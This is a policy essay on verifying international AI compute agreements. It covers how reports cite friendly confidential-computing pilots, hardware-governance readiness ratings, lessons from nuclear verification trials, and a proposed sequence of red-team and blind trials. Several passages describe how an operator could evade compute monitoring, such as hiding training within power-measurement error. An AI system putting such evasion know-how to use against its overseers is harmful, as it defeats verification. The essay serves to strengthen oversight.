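Most officials will never read the technical report on a pilot. They are more likely to learn about it from a sentence or footnote in a policy paper, which has little room to explain what the trial left untested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that policy proposals that ignore cheating can create a false sense of security and delay better designs. One way to check whether the demonstrations have had that effect is to look at what claims each analysis uses them to support and what warnings it includes.

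### The 2024 pilot in studies of treaty verification

Baker and colleagues published their working paper in July 2025, seven months after OpenMined described its pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They mention the pilot in a passage on confidential computing, which they say has "existing, though likely limited, implementations and uses". They write that the institute used some of this technology "to run confidential AI safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined". In the next sentence, they warn that current versions may be hackable and refer to a list of six security problems.

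The passage makes only the modest claim that the technology exists and that people have used it, and its warning about chips is the right one for a reader interested in treaties. But it describes the pilot too favorably. It doesn't mention that GPT-2 and public data stood in for the real secrets, so someone who knew only this passage would picture a government institute testing one of Anthropic's own models for dangers. Even a reader who took the warning seriously could still believe that a confidential evaluation with real secrets took place in 2024.

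Baker and colleagues handle another demonstration more carefully. They describe certificates in which a chip signs a statement of how it produced a model, and cite an open-source version from 2023. They call that version limited and explain that a treaty would require more than it demonstrated. The chip would have to certify everything it did, so that the operator could not delete a certificate or avoid making one.

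They also do not treat the 2024 pilot as having completed the necessary work. Their list of open challenges includes pilot programmes and red teaming as separate items.

Harack and colleagues cite the pilot in a footnote on page 50 of a report of more than 160 pages. The footnote supports a very broad claim, that confidential computing lets the two sides evaluate "any digital object" while protecting their secrets. They present the pilot as a practical example of applying the technology to "a cooperative verification problem".

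Harack and colleagues use "cooperative" for verification in which the inspected state takes part, as opposed to unilateral methods such as satellite photography and spying. The term would also cover two bitter rivals that let inspectors into each other's data centres. It is therefore not a caveat about the willing operator, and readers can't learn from the footnote that everyone in the pilot wanted it to succeed.

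Harack and colleagues caution that it is "certainly not guaranteed" that the approach will be robust enough for agreements between states, because a state skilled in cyberattacks might find a flaw and use it to steal hidden data or corrupt the checks. They add in footnotes that NVIDIA did not intend the protected mode on the H100's generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

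Their executive summary is more hopeful. They see potential for a "rapid rollout" that could cover an important share of AI computing, because some leading chips already have confidential computing. They base this on features that customers can already buy, not on the pilot, and they assume that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. They also say that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today, so they do not present the technology as ready for a treaty.

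Harack's own later paper, *AI Verification*, makes the strongest claim for the pilot, citing it as a sign that private verification is already possible. The paper warns only later that a determined state might break the technology, so a reader who stops before that warning would conclude much more than the pilot can support.

### The same judgement without the pilot

If the pilot had made analysts overconfident, those who cite it should sound more confident than those who don't. Scher and Thiergart's report allows a rough comparison because it came out in November 2024, shortly before OpenMined published its account. They discuss nearly the same use of the technology, with one country testing another's model inside a trusted execution environment. They expected minimal versions to be available soon, but thought existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

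Eight months later Baker and colleagues could write that versions existed, but they had the same doubt about the chips. What had changed was the answer to the engineering question, which is roughly what one would expect after a test that nobody tried to defeat. (The two papers have different authors, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

Scher and Thiergart also name three difficulties in testing a foreign model: making sure it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that measure something useful. The 2024 pilot was relevant mainly to security. It used GPT-2, which everyone knew was not the model Anthropic was really using, so nobody had to establish that it was the right model.

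O'Gara and colleagues cite no governance pilot, yet their view of enclaves is much the same, so analysts could evidently reach it without hearing of the pilot. They think enclaves could let an auditor test a model without extracting its weights, but they say the physical security of current enclaves was not designed for an untrusted operator. They expect attackers to have more reason to break these components if they are used to enforce rules, and they want researchers to test them rigorously against the new threats. An auditor may also learn too little from one protected chip, since training a leading model takes many.

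Baker and colleagues cite the pilot to show that the technology exists, as do Harack and colleagues. A chipmaker's product page could also have shown this. The passages that cite the pilot leave out its most useful result, which was how much of the session was spent agreeing on what to run.

A few more words would have made the citations harder to misread. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a classification from Aarne and colleagues that sorts settings by how hard an attacker will try:

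- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden.
- In an openly adversarial one, they will spend a great deal and don't care who finds out.

The pilots fall below even the mildest of these settings, because they had no attacker. An author could say so in half a line.

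### What a readiness rating measures

Maturity scales could also exaggerate a pilot by reducing it to a one-word rating that readers then apply to every use of the technology. The most detailed scale is in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026 by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about it and enforcing rules on it. Ansari adapted the four ratings from technology readiness levels, a nine-step engineering scale that runs from a basic idea to a system in regular use. Many mechanisms appear more than once in the paper's table because Ansari rates different versions separately.

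| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (levels 7–9) | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' billing records; software that recognises AI training on cooperative clouds; rough power monitoring; chip trade data; physical inspection; denial of cloud access; export controls; licences based on reporting; monitoring of chip factories |
| Near-term (levels 4–6) | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers; software that recognises disguised training; power monitoring that picks out AI work; locating chips by software; a chip registry; attestation built on commercial enclaves; outside limits on cluster size; full controls on chip production |
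| Requires R&D (levels 2–3) | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip; enclave attestation of workloads; cryptographic proof of training; separate processors that watch AI chips; tamper-resistant location hardware; attestation that resists a state; off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative (level 1) | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' keys; networking limits built into chips; remote disabling, once political objections count |

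Six of the 20 mechanisms are for verification, and Ansari considers only one of them, physical inspection of the site, deployable now. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, separate monitoring processors and off-switches are all in the core of the treaty system Ansari describes, and they still need research. Physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain are exceptions, since they are in the same core but governments can already use both, at least in part.

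Enclave attestation, the technology used in the OpenMined pilots, is not part of that core. Ansari thinks it is better suited to domestic regulation and voluntary industry schemes.

Ansari's rating scale fits pilots awkwardly because it has no place to record whether the operator in a trial was willing. Ansari puts enclave attestation of workloads in the category for mechanisms without a working prototype, but OpenMined had described a working one on an H100 sixteen months earlier, which Ansari's discussion does not mention. Counting it might have raised the mechanism two steps to the top rating, which requires only a functional prototype. That rating would be fair for a company that wants customers to check its claims, but badly wrong for a rival state. Ansari's lower rating is defensible because it applies only to "governance-grade" use.

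Engineers normally award the upper readiness levels for tests in the setting where people will use the technology. The Gemini pilots would therefore score well for commercial evaluations, which run in a company's cloud. They could still deserve a low rating for treaty verification, because the setting there is a data centre whose owner may be cheating, and none of the demonstrations took place in one.

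Ansari gives software that recognises AI training two ratings, deployable where the operator cooperates and near-term where the operator disguises its work. Two ratings are better than one, but little evidence supports the second. Near-term is supposed to mean that engineering will be enough, but nobody has systematically tested these programs against disguise, so fundamental research might still be necessary. Ansari notes that the ratings are one author's assessment of the literature, not the result of formal consultation with experts.

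Some of the qualifications are missing from parts of the paper itself. In Ansari's summary table, software that recognises training appears under both ratings with no mention of cooperation, so a reader can't tell why it is listed twice. Ansari later groups enclave attestation with other tools for domestic regulation and describes them all as "either currently deployable or near-term", although the paper rates attestation as needing research. A domestic regulator can manage with weaker security than a treaty inspector, which may explain the difference, but the passage doesn't include this explanation.

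The technical limits that policy analyses cite can also go out of date. Ansari repeats an earlier observation that GPUs in protected mode could not yet work together on one job, but Asad and Grunseid have since benchmarked a single model running across eight protected B200s. Readiness has therefore improved in one respect since the sources behind the rating appeared, but no more is known about a cheating owner than before.

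A mistaken rating could affect policy. Ansari advises governments to fund research on mechanisms in the two lowest categories, and not to pass rules that depend on them as if they already existed. An official who moved enclave attestation up the scale because of a friendly pilot might pass such rules and leave the research unfunded. Delaying the research could leave too little time. Ansari cites estimates that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so work begun in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. On Ansari's pessimistic view, advanced chipmaking could have spread too widely by about 2032 for governments to insist on such mechanisms.

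### Assurance levels that depend on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes another scale, based on how much the checker takes on trust. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable models.

AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all such companies. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leaders, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, the top level, auditors should be able to rule out any significant deception by the company. Ansari's account of AAL-4 includes inspections at short notice, attestation of the hardware, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring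 designed to catch deception. These measures are much closer to an inspection of a rival state than to any of the pilots.

Repeating a trial with a willing operator would not raise its level on this scale, however smoothly it ran, because higher levels require the auditor to assume less. For example, AVERI (Brundage's own organisation) accepted uninspected code in its Gemini pilot, which an auditor trying to rule out deception could not do.

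Brundage and colleagues recommend that leading companies carry out "early pilots" of AAL-3, followed by pilots of AAL-4. The phrase "early pilots" could mislead if quoted alone, because it refers to future work. They do not say that earlier demonstrations reached either level.

They also use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake that critics of the pilots fear, a wrong conclusion reached by examining one part of a system as if it were enough to judge the whole. They are concerned about people who test a model and think they have assessed the company. Someone who concludes that a state's data centres can be verified because one enclave protected one set of questions makes the same error on a larger scale.

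### A small sample from overlapping authors

Most of these citations use a demonstration to show that something exists, including both examples in Baker and colleagues and the footnote in Harack and colleagues. Ansari uses the results on recognising AI training to support a maturity rating, with a condition about cooperation. Neither of the treaty studies uses the 2024 pilot as evidence that the process is practical for the people involved, although its organisers set out to learn whether it was. None of the cited passages contains a claim that a demonstration has made verification ready for a treaty between rivals. Harack comes closest, with a qualified statement that private verification is already possible.

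Policy analyses seem to repeat the security warnings in the work they cite. Harack and colleagues cite O'Gara and colleagues on the weakness of enclaves against sophisticated attacks, and Ansari repeats Brundage and colleagues' statement that the top assurance levels are not yet feasible. The analyses are less reliable in repeating what a pilot actually did, as the omission of GPT-2 shows.

A warning that was accurate when written can become too weak. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues had reasons to expect that current chips could be hacked, but repeating their warning unchanged after the physical attacks of October 2025 would understate the problem. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true, and citations of pilots would benefit from the same rule.

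At least three analyses cite the 2024 pilot, and none of them overstates what it showed about states. That is weak evidence about policy writing in general. If a share *r* of all such citations were overstatements, the chance that three picked at random would all be sound is

(1 − r)³

Even if half of all citations overstated the pilot, three sound ones would turn up one time in eight.

These three were not picked at random, and they are not independent. Brundage co-wrote both treaty studies. Harack led one of them and wrote the later paper. Scher, who had already written for MIRI about the weakness of existing chips, co-wrote the study that Harack led. Brundage, Harack and Scher are specialists who know the technology's faults, so they are among the people least likely to be misled by a smooth trial.

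Officials and journalists with less time to read are more likely to be misled, though probably not by these reports, because the summaries of both treaty studies omit the pilot. The Gemini pilots may be more tempting to cite as evidence, because they involved a commercial model and real secrets. Google announced them in August 2026, too late for Baker, Ansari, Brundage or their colleagues to cite them.

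## What cooperative trials contributed to nuclear arms control

AI researchers who write about verification often look to nuclear history for support. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write that a 1988 American-Soviet experiment helped advance arms control agreements, and they think verification may be a suitable area for rivals to cooperate in today. Cankaya's warning against relying on mutually trusted chips also draws on nuclear history. The nuclear trials differed a good deal in who took part and whether anyone tried to cheat.

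### Two bombs in 1988

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification for 16 years. The public argument was about measurement. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe it in detail in *The Politics of Verification*. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American campaign group with its own seismic project in the Soviet Union.

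Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants worked out from explosions of known size. The correction is necessary because the hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens the waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. Without it, a formula based on Nevada overestimates the yields of Soviet tests. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

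In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force agreed that a correction was needed, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Legal Soviet tests close to the limit therefore tended to look like violations, and in the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 and seismology to within a factor of 2, so 95% of seismic readings for a 150-kilotonne bomb would fall between 75 and 300 kilotonnes.

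At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try out verification methods on real nuclear explosions, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). They exploded one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side let the other's scientists measure the yield at its test site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* describes this Joint Verification Experiment as the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to meet and work together.

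The Nevada result embarrassed the American hosts because CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' own instrument had registered a "violation", but the reading was consistent with a legal test, given CORRTEX's stated margin of error. For the Soviet bomb, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements. They took this as support for earlier findings that past Soviet tests had complied with the treaty.

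A willing host was useful here because neither government had a motive to disguise its bomb, so any disagreement between the instruments came from instrument error. A willing operator is useful for the same reason when measuring how often an honest operator's computers fail a check.

The two countries then agreed on new verification protocols, and the Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990. Earlier that year, the Bush administration had softened the accusation of "likely" violations, saying instead that past evidence suggested some violations.

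The experiment tested almost nothing about evasion, because everyone knew where and when the bombs would go off. CORRTEX needs a cable beside the bomb before the explosion, so, as van der Vink and Paine point out, it is no use against a secret test. Attestation is likewise no use against undeclared computing.

Even at an announced test, visitors using CORRTEX need to know exactly how the host has placed the bomb. Near the treaty limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 both hosts wanted the visitors to get such details right, but a host trying to hide a large test would have wanted to mislead them.

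### Whether the trial or the politics came first

The experiment took place because two governments had already decided to settle the dispute. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was mostly about a complete ban on nuclear testing. In their view, the Reagan administration opposed a ban and used doubts about measurement to delay it. They quote a former Pentagon official who said that some colleagues regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on a method that was irrelevant to a complete ban would make the ban easier to put off.

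The Nixon and Ford administrations had been content with the factor of 2. They reasoned that a series of illegal tests would be noticed and that a single one would bring little military advantage. The statistics support them. A 300-kilotonne test had less than one chance in 40 of reading as 150 or lower. On the same assumptions, a 200-kilotonne test would have passed about one time in five, and five such tests in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. (This treats the errors as independent. A wrong correction for the rock would shift every reading the same way.)

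Better accuracy was also available without CORRTEX. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, combining them gives

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Combining three methods that each have a factor-of-2 uncertainty would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

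A seismic project by Paine's employer, the NRDC, gives proponents of early trials a better precedent. In May 1986, more than two years before the governments' experiment, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site. The project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments on its territory, which American planners in the 1970s had thought unlikely. Other American scientists then negotiated a larger network, whose stations were operating across the former Soviet Union by 1993.

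But the success of a private trial did not change the White House's position. In 1987, members of Congress proposed a government network of 12 stations, and the administration rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no data from inside the Soviet Union.

The trials of the 1980s gave the two countries methods, data and working relationships that negotiators could use once their leaders wanted an agreement. The trials are poor evidence that a trial can make leaders want an agreement. It is also hard to judge how much the 1988 experiment contributed to ratification, because the Cold War was ending at the same time.

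### An American trial with fake weapons

In 1967, twenty-one years before the joint experiment, the United States ran a trial that did include cheating. The US government had proposed that both superpowers destroy nuclear weapons and transfer the uranium and plutonium to peaceful uses. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department carried out Field Test FT-34 at four weapons plants, as part of Project Cloud Gap, to find out whether inspectors could confirm such destruction.

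The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a trial in which all the participants were American. The organisers mixed 32 fake weapons with 40 real ones that were due for retirement, and the inspectors, nearly all of them serving military officers, had to tell the two apart. Different teams had different levels of access, and specialists counted the secrets revealed at each level.

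| What the inspectors could examine | Real weapons judged real | Fakes judged fake | Secret items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside of the weapon | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also parts visible through access doors, with a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also readings from more sensitive radiation instruments | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

Inspectors with the least access could not reliably tell real weapons from fakes. They accepted 85% of the real weapons and 97% of the fakes, so a verdict of "real" was, if anything, slight evidence that a weapon was fake (a likelihood ratio of about 0.88). With X-rays the ratio rose to 2.5, which is still modest. Overall, the teams with the least access were right 49% of the time, whereas calling every weapon real without looking would have been right 56% of the time. A trial with only real weapons would have made the procedure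 look promising, because these teams would have been right 85% of the time.

These figures partly reflect the rules of the test. The inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubt, and the organisers had built the fakes to look genuine at particular levels of access. A cheating state would presumably make its fakes at least as carefully.

The inspectors did even worse in the laboratory, where the hosts secretly switched materials and altered equipment. The hosts interfered with 187 of 504 operations on samples of uranium and plutonium, and the inspectors noticed seven of these interferences, or about 4%. They noticed most of the seven because equipment malfunctioned or laboratory staff made a mistake. The hosts got better at deception with practice, and the last team of inspectors, three experienced laboratory scientists, missed all 12 attempts. The agency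 concluded that inspectors need complete control of the laboratory that analyses the samples.

Honest mistakes also caused trouble. The inspectors tried to check that the parts leaving the plants weighed the same as the weapons going in, but poor scales and copying errors left up to 800 pounds unexplained in one batch. That was only about 3% of the weight of an average batch, but about 93% of the weight of the nuclear material recovered from an average batch. Accounting for chip-hours in a data centre poses much the same difficulty.

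Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had expected little from the exercise and were no more impressed afterwards. The commission's internal memorandum *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) notes that X-rays revealed a great deal about weapon design but did not assure inspectors that a weapon was real. The staff also thought it hardly mattered whether the weapons were real, as long as the other country handed over the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium.

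The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drew the opposite lesson. It wrote that "FT-34 showed that all problems cannot be anticipated" and recommended another full test, with the actual weapons and buildings, before any foreigner inspected them. The agency has the stronger argument. The commission's staff may have guessed that inspectors could be fooled, but a negotiator could not have learned from a guess that inspectors would catch 4% of attempts. A country can also learn this much about cheating without its rival's help, since FT-34 needed only American plants, American inspectors and about 43 person-years of work.

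### Allies in the roles of rivals

Later trials of warhead dismantlement involved a second, friendly country. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working together in 2007. They invented a nuclear-armed state called Torland and a non-nuclear one called Luvania, and took turns playing the host. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes an exercise in December 2010 in which Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

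The organisers told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help, which was enough to undermine the inspection. The Norwegian inspectors received no building plans, so they could not tell whether material could leave by another route. The hosts would not explain how the weapon containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would hold. They also worried that the host could fake their radiation detector's readings, and safety rules hindered them more than they had expected. They left without a suitable plan for future inspections.

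The inspection in this exercise could fail without anyone cheating. The two governments noted that a helpful host had made the work much easier, and concluded that only clear procedures agreed in advance would protect inspectors if the host's behaviour changed. The AI pilots had very helpful hosts, so their timings and procedures may be a poor guide to inspections hosted by even an honest but cautious government.

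Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, an evidence-based judgement that one would notice if the other side cheated. They warn that familiarity can lead people to mistake trust for confidence. Repeated AI verification pilots among friendly organisations could easily cause the same confusion.

The United States and Britain held a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011 as the fictional states of Tachonia and Avalonia. Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016) describes how the two sides negotiated over equipment and procedures before a visit to verify the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the exercise showed how easily confidence in the process could be disrupted,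 even though the players were close allies.

### Instruments that both sides have to trust

An inspector who measures a warhead must not learn its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and displays only whether the object passed. The host has to be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure nobody has rigged the result. An enclave that tests a secret AI model has to give both parties the same assurances.

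Britain and Norway built such a device to check whether plutonium contains enough of one isotope to count as weapons-grade. They tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. They wrote its software twice, once in a high-level language and once in a language much closer to machine code, to find out which was easier to check. After eight years they still called it a research tool and expected difficulties in using it for real inspections.

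Arms control specialists call the host's examination of an instrument certification and the inspector's examination authentication. The two can conflict, because certification protects the host's secrets but also gives the host a good opportunity to tamper with the instrument. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could take it partly apart for up to eight hours, with an inspector present, and between inspections it stayed in a building the host controlled. New START could manage with limited authentication largely because its measurements were also limited. Direct measurements of warheads would need stricter checks.

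Some designers have responded by making the electronics simpler. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes replacing an integrated circuit with separate analog parts large enough to inspect. This leaves fewer things to check, but someone could still insert a tampered-with component during manufacture or shipping. The design also leaves open how to authenticate the detector, the cables and the power supply.

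So Cankaya's warning about complicated chips is well founded, but the same history gives less support to the idea that verification is hopeless without trusted electronics. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest systems for monitoring civilian nuclear material, missile limits and test bans, though undiscovered failures would not appear in this record. On-site inspections under the missile treaties mostly involved simple measurements. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, recall the 30 Americans who lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked every truck that left over 13 years. Counting AI chips could be as simple as this, but finding out what they compute is more complicated.

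### The owner as ally and as suspect

The closest nuclear parallel to the dispute over the AI pilots is equipment that works well in one setting and is then used in another. Governments use seals, cameras and guards to protect their own nuclear material from thieves and disloyal staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar devices to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Both activities are called "safeguards".

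Johnston and Maerli (2003) argue in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* that the two kinds of safeguards share a name but have entirely different opponents. Domestic safeguards treat the building's owner as the defender, whose staff and fences help keep intruders out, whereas international safeguards treat the owner as the suspect. They mention a proposal to count security fences at Russian nuclear sites as helping treaty monitoring, although Russia owned the fences and was the country under inspection.

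Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can have a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or a small group. A thief who is caught may go to prison or be shot, while an official who cheats on government orders has little to fear personally. Inspectors also have to leave equipment unattended in the inspected state's building, and Johnston and Maerli thought the seals of the time were too weak to protect it.

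Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined two types of those seals that the United States had developed for its own facilities and the IAEA later adopted. American laboratory staff said they had modified the seals before the IAEA began using them, but the team found only very minor changes.

Commercial confidential computing closely resembles domestic safeguards, and a treaty inspection that relied on the same chips would resemble international ones. Johnston and Maerli accept that some equipment can serve both kinds of safeguards, but they object to borrowing equipment from one for the other without a new analysis of the opponent.

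Field trials alone do not provide that analysis. Johnston and Maerli write that the IAEA's approval process includes full-scale testing of new equipment to check that it meets agreed safety and security standards. They present this mainly as a reassurance to the host, whose plant the equipment might endanger. They do not say whether the agency also required someone to try to defeat the equipment, and practice may have changed since 2003.

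Weak equipment can still be useful to diplomats. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written by specialists in defeating security devices, argues that measures which only look secure can encourage openness and trust, and may temporarily deter an attacker. A cooperative AI demonstration could help in the same way, if nobody relies on it to detect cheating.

### Three inspections or seven

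A government could know a detection rate perfectly and still not know whether to sign a treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the test-ban talks of early 1963 as an example. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, rather than findings from seismologists. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

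The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 had a similar origin. According to van der Vink and Paine, the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits. The highest was probably chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

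Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects the same kind of argument over limits on AI training. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run the system must detect, how reliably and how soon. Opponents of a treaty could treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Daley also describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and the doubt leads the other side's sceptics to demand more access.

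Measurements still matter to such judgements. Hardly any government would accept inspectors who miss 96% of attempted deceptions, and FT-34 made it possible to discuss that number. Daley favours joint testing before negotiating positions become fixed, and cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group's technical work came before political agreement, but it could build on existing arms control institutions, and AI would need much shorter cycles of testing.

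How far this applies to AI depends partly on what the rivals want. Daley draws lessons about method from arms control but doubts that the strategic situation is comparable. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a lead in AI could become a permanent advantage, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.

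Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to further practical differences. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspection rules for chemical weapons written in 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Seismic stations around the world readily detect any underground nuclear explosion of 150 kilotons or more, whether or not the country responsible cooperates. A forbidden training run inside a known data centre produces no signal that outsiders can recognise as easily.

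## How a test against an unwilling operator could be run

A government or company can start testing whether AI verification withstands cheating without a rival's help, as the United States did with its fake weapons in 1967. People on both sides of the dispute over pilots with willing operators have asked for such tests. Gloria Z is hopeful about enclaves and expects years of red-teaming to build confidence in them. Cankaya would not let a treaty depend on enclaves and wants experts to attack a different design, first on paper and then in the laboratory.

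The two camps could probably also agree on what counts as a defeat. Cankaya asks whether a red team can run undeclared work on the monitored machines at a significant scale and get the results out. This is a better target than breaking a particular chip, because an operator may be able to hide forbidden work without tampering with the chips.

### From a friendly trial to a trial between rivals

A sensible sequence would start with the cheapest tests and make the operator less helpful at each step.

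| Test | What it adds | What success can support |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly trial | A complete system and a willing operator | The parts work together, organisations can use them and the cost is bearable |
| Independent review | Outsiders who examine the design, the code and the assumptions | Weak support for resistance to an ordinary dishonest operator |
| Red team with physical access | Paid attackers with a stated budget and their own copies of the equipment | Resistance to an ordinary dishonest operator; for a state, only a rough minimum for the cost of an attack |
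| Blind trial | Violations at times the verifier does not know | A measured detection rate for the kinds of cheating tried |
| Trial between rival states | Governments that examine and attack each other's equipment | Some direct evidence about resistance to a state |

Independent review is worth doing before anyone hires attackers, since it can catch mistakes that an honest operator would miss, such as the one in Amodo's first wipe times. The reviewers should also write down which result would refute the system's security claim.

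Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project that comes close to the red-team step. A government-funded research institute has agreed to host verification equipment on two servers that run real workloads and have 16 H100s in total. The equipment is meant to check where the machines are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. Lucid builds and repairs the system, but the institute decides how to attack it and does not show Lucid the plan in advance. Rules set before testing begins require the results to be published even if the attacks succeed.

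Separating the builder from the attacker improves on the pilots. But Lucid's announcement gives no budget for the attackers, so a failed attack would be hard to interpret. If a team with $100,000 failed, a state would learn almost nothing about what a team with $100 million could do.

Lucid's technical targets are also modest by treaty standards. One is to estimate the amount of computing from power readings with an error of at most 10%. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a steady error of that size could conceal the work of 1,000 GPUs, and just 100 could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about four months. Lucid does not rely on power readings alone, and it says the system is not treaty-grade.

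A blind trial tests the people as well as the equipment. A referee could draw up a random schedule of weeks in which the operator's staff break the rules by running harmless jobs that the test forbids. The verifier would know neither the dates nor the number of violations. The referee could publish a hash of the schedule at the start to prove later that nobody had changed it. The hash should also cover a long random number, or the verifier could work out the schedule by hashing every possible one.

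In a trial between rival states, each government would be both operator and verifier, so it would worry about leaked secrets as well as rigged results. Cankaya wants the parts both sides rely on to be easy to swap, so either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

A government can keep a successful attack secret, so its rival learns little from being told that the attacks failed. Each government would have to get most of its confidence from having its own attackers play the rival. A joint trial would still let each side check that the equipment in the other's data centre is the same as the equipment it attacked at home, and would show whether the procedures work when the host is suspicious.

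### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a verifier misses a share m of all violations. If the violations are independent, the chance that it catches every one of n violations in a blind trial is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which a perfect score would be only 5% likely:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a verifier catches all of 30 violations, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 9.5%, so it may still be missing nearly one violation in ten. If it catches 29 of the 30, the bound rises to about 15%. If it catches all of 300, the bound is about 1%.

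The number of trials needed depends on how much a state would gain from undetected cheating compared with what it would lose if caught. By the simple calculation used earlier, if the gain and loss are equal, the detection rate must be just over one half to deter cheating. Detecting cheating in five out of five trials would establish that rate with 95% confidence. If the gain were nine times the loss, the rate would have to exceed 90%, and the verifier would need to detect cheating in 29 out of 29 trials.

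Those numbers are feasible. Lucid's project is due to last 18 months (about 78 weeks). If each trial took a week, one cluster would have time for 30 violations and 48 honest weeks. Running 300 violations on one cluster would take nearly six years even with no honest weeks, so the testers would need shorter trials or more clusters.

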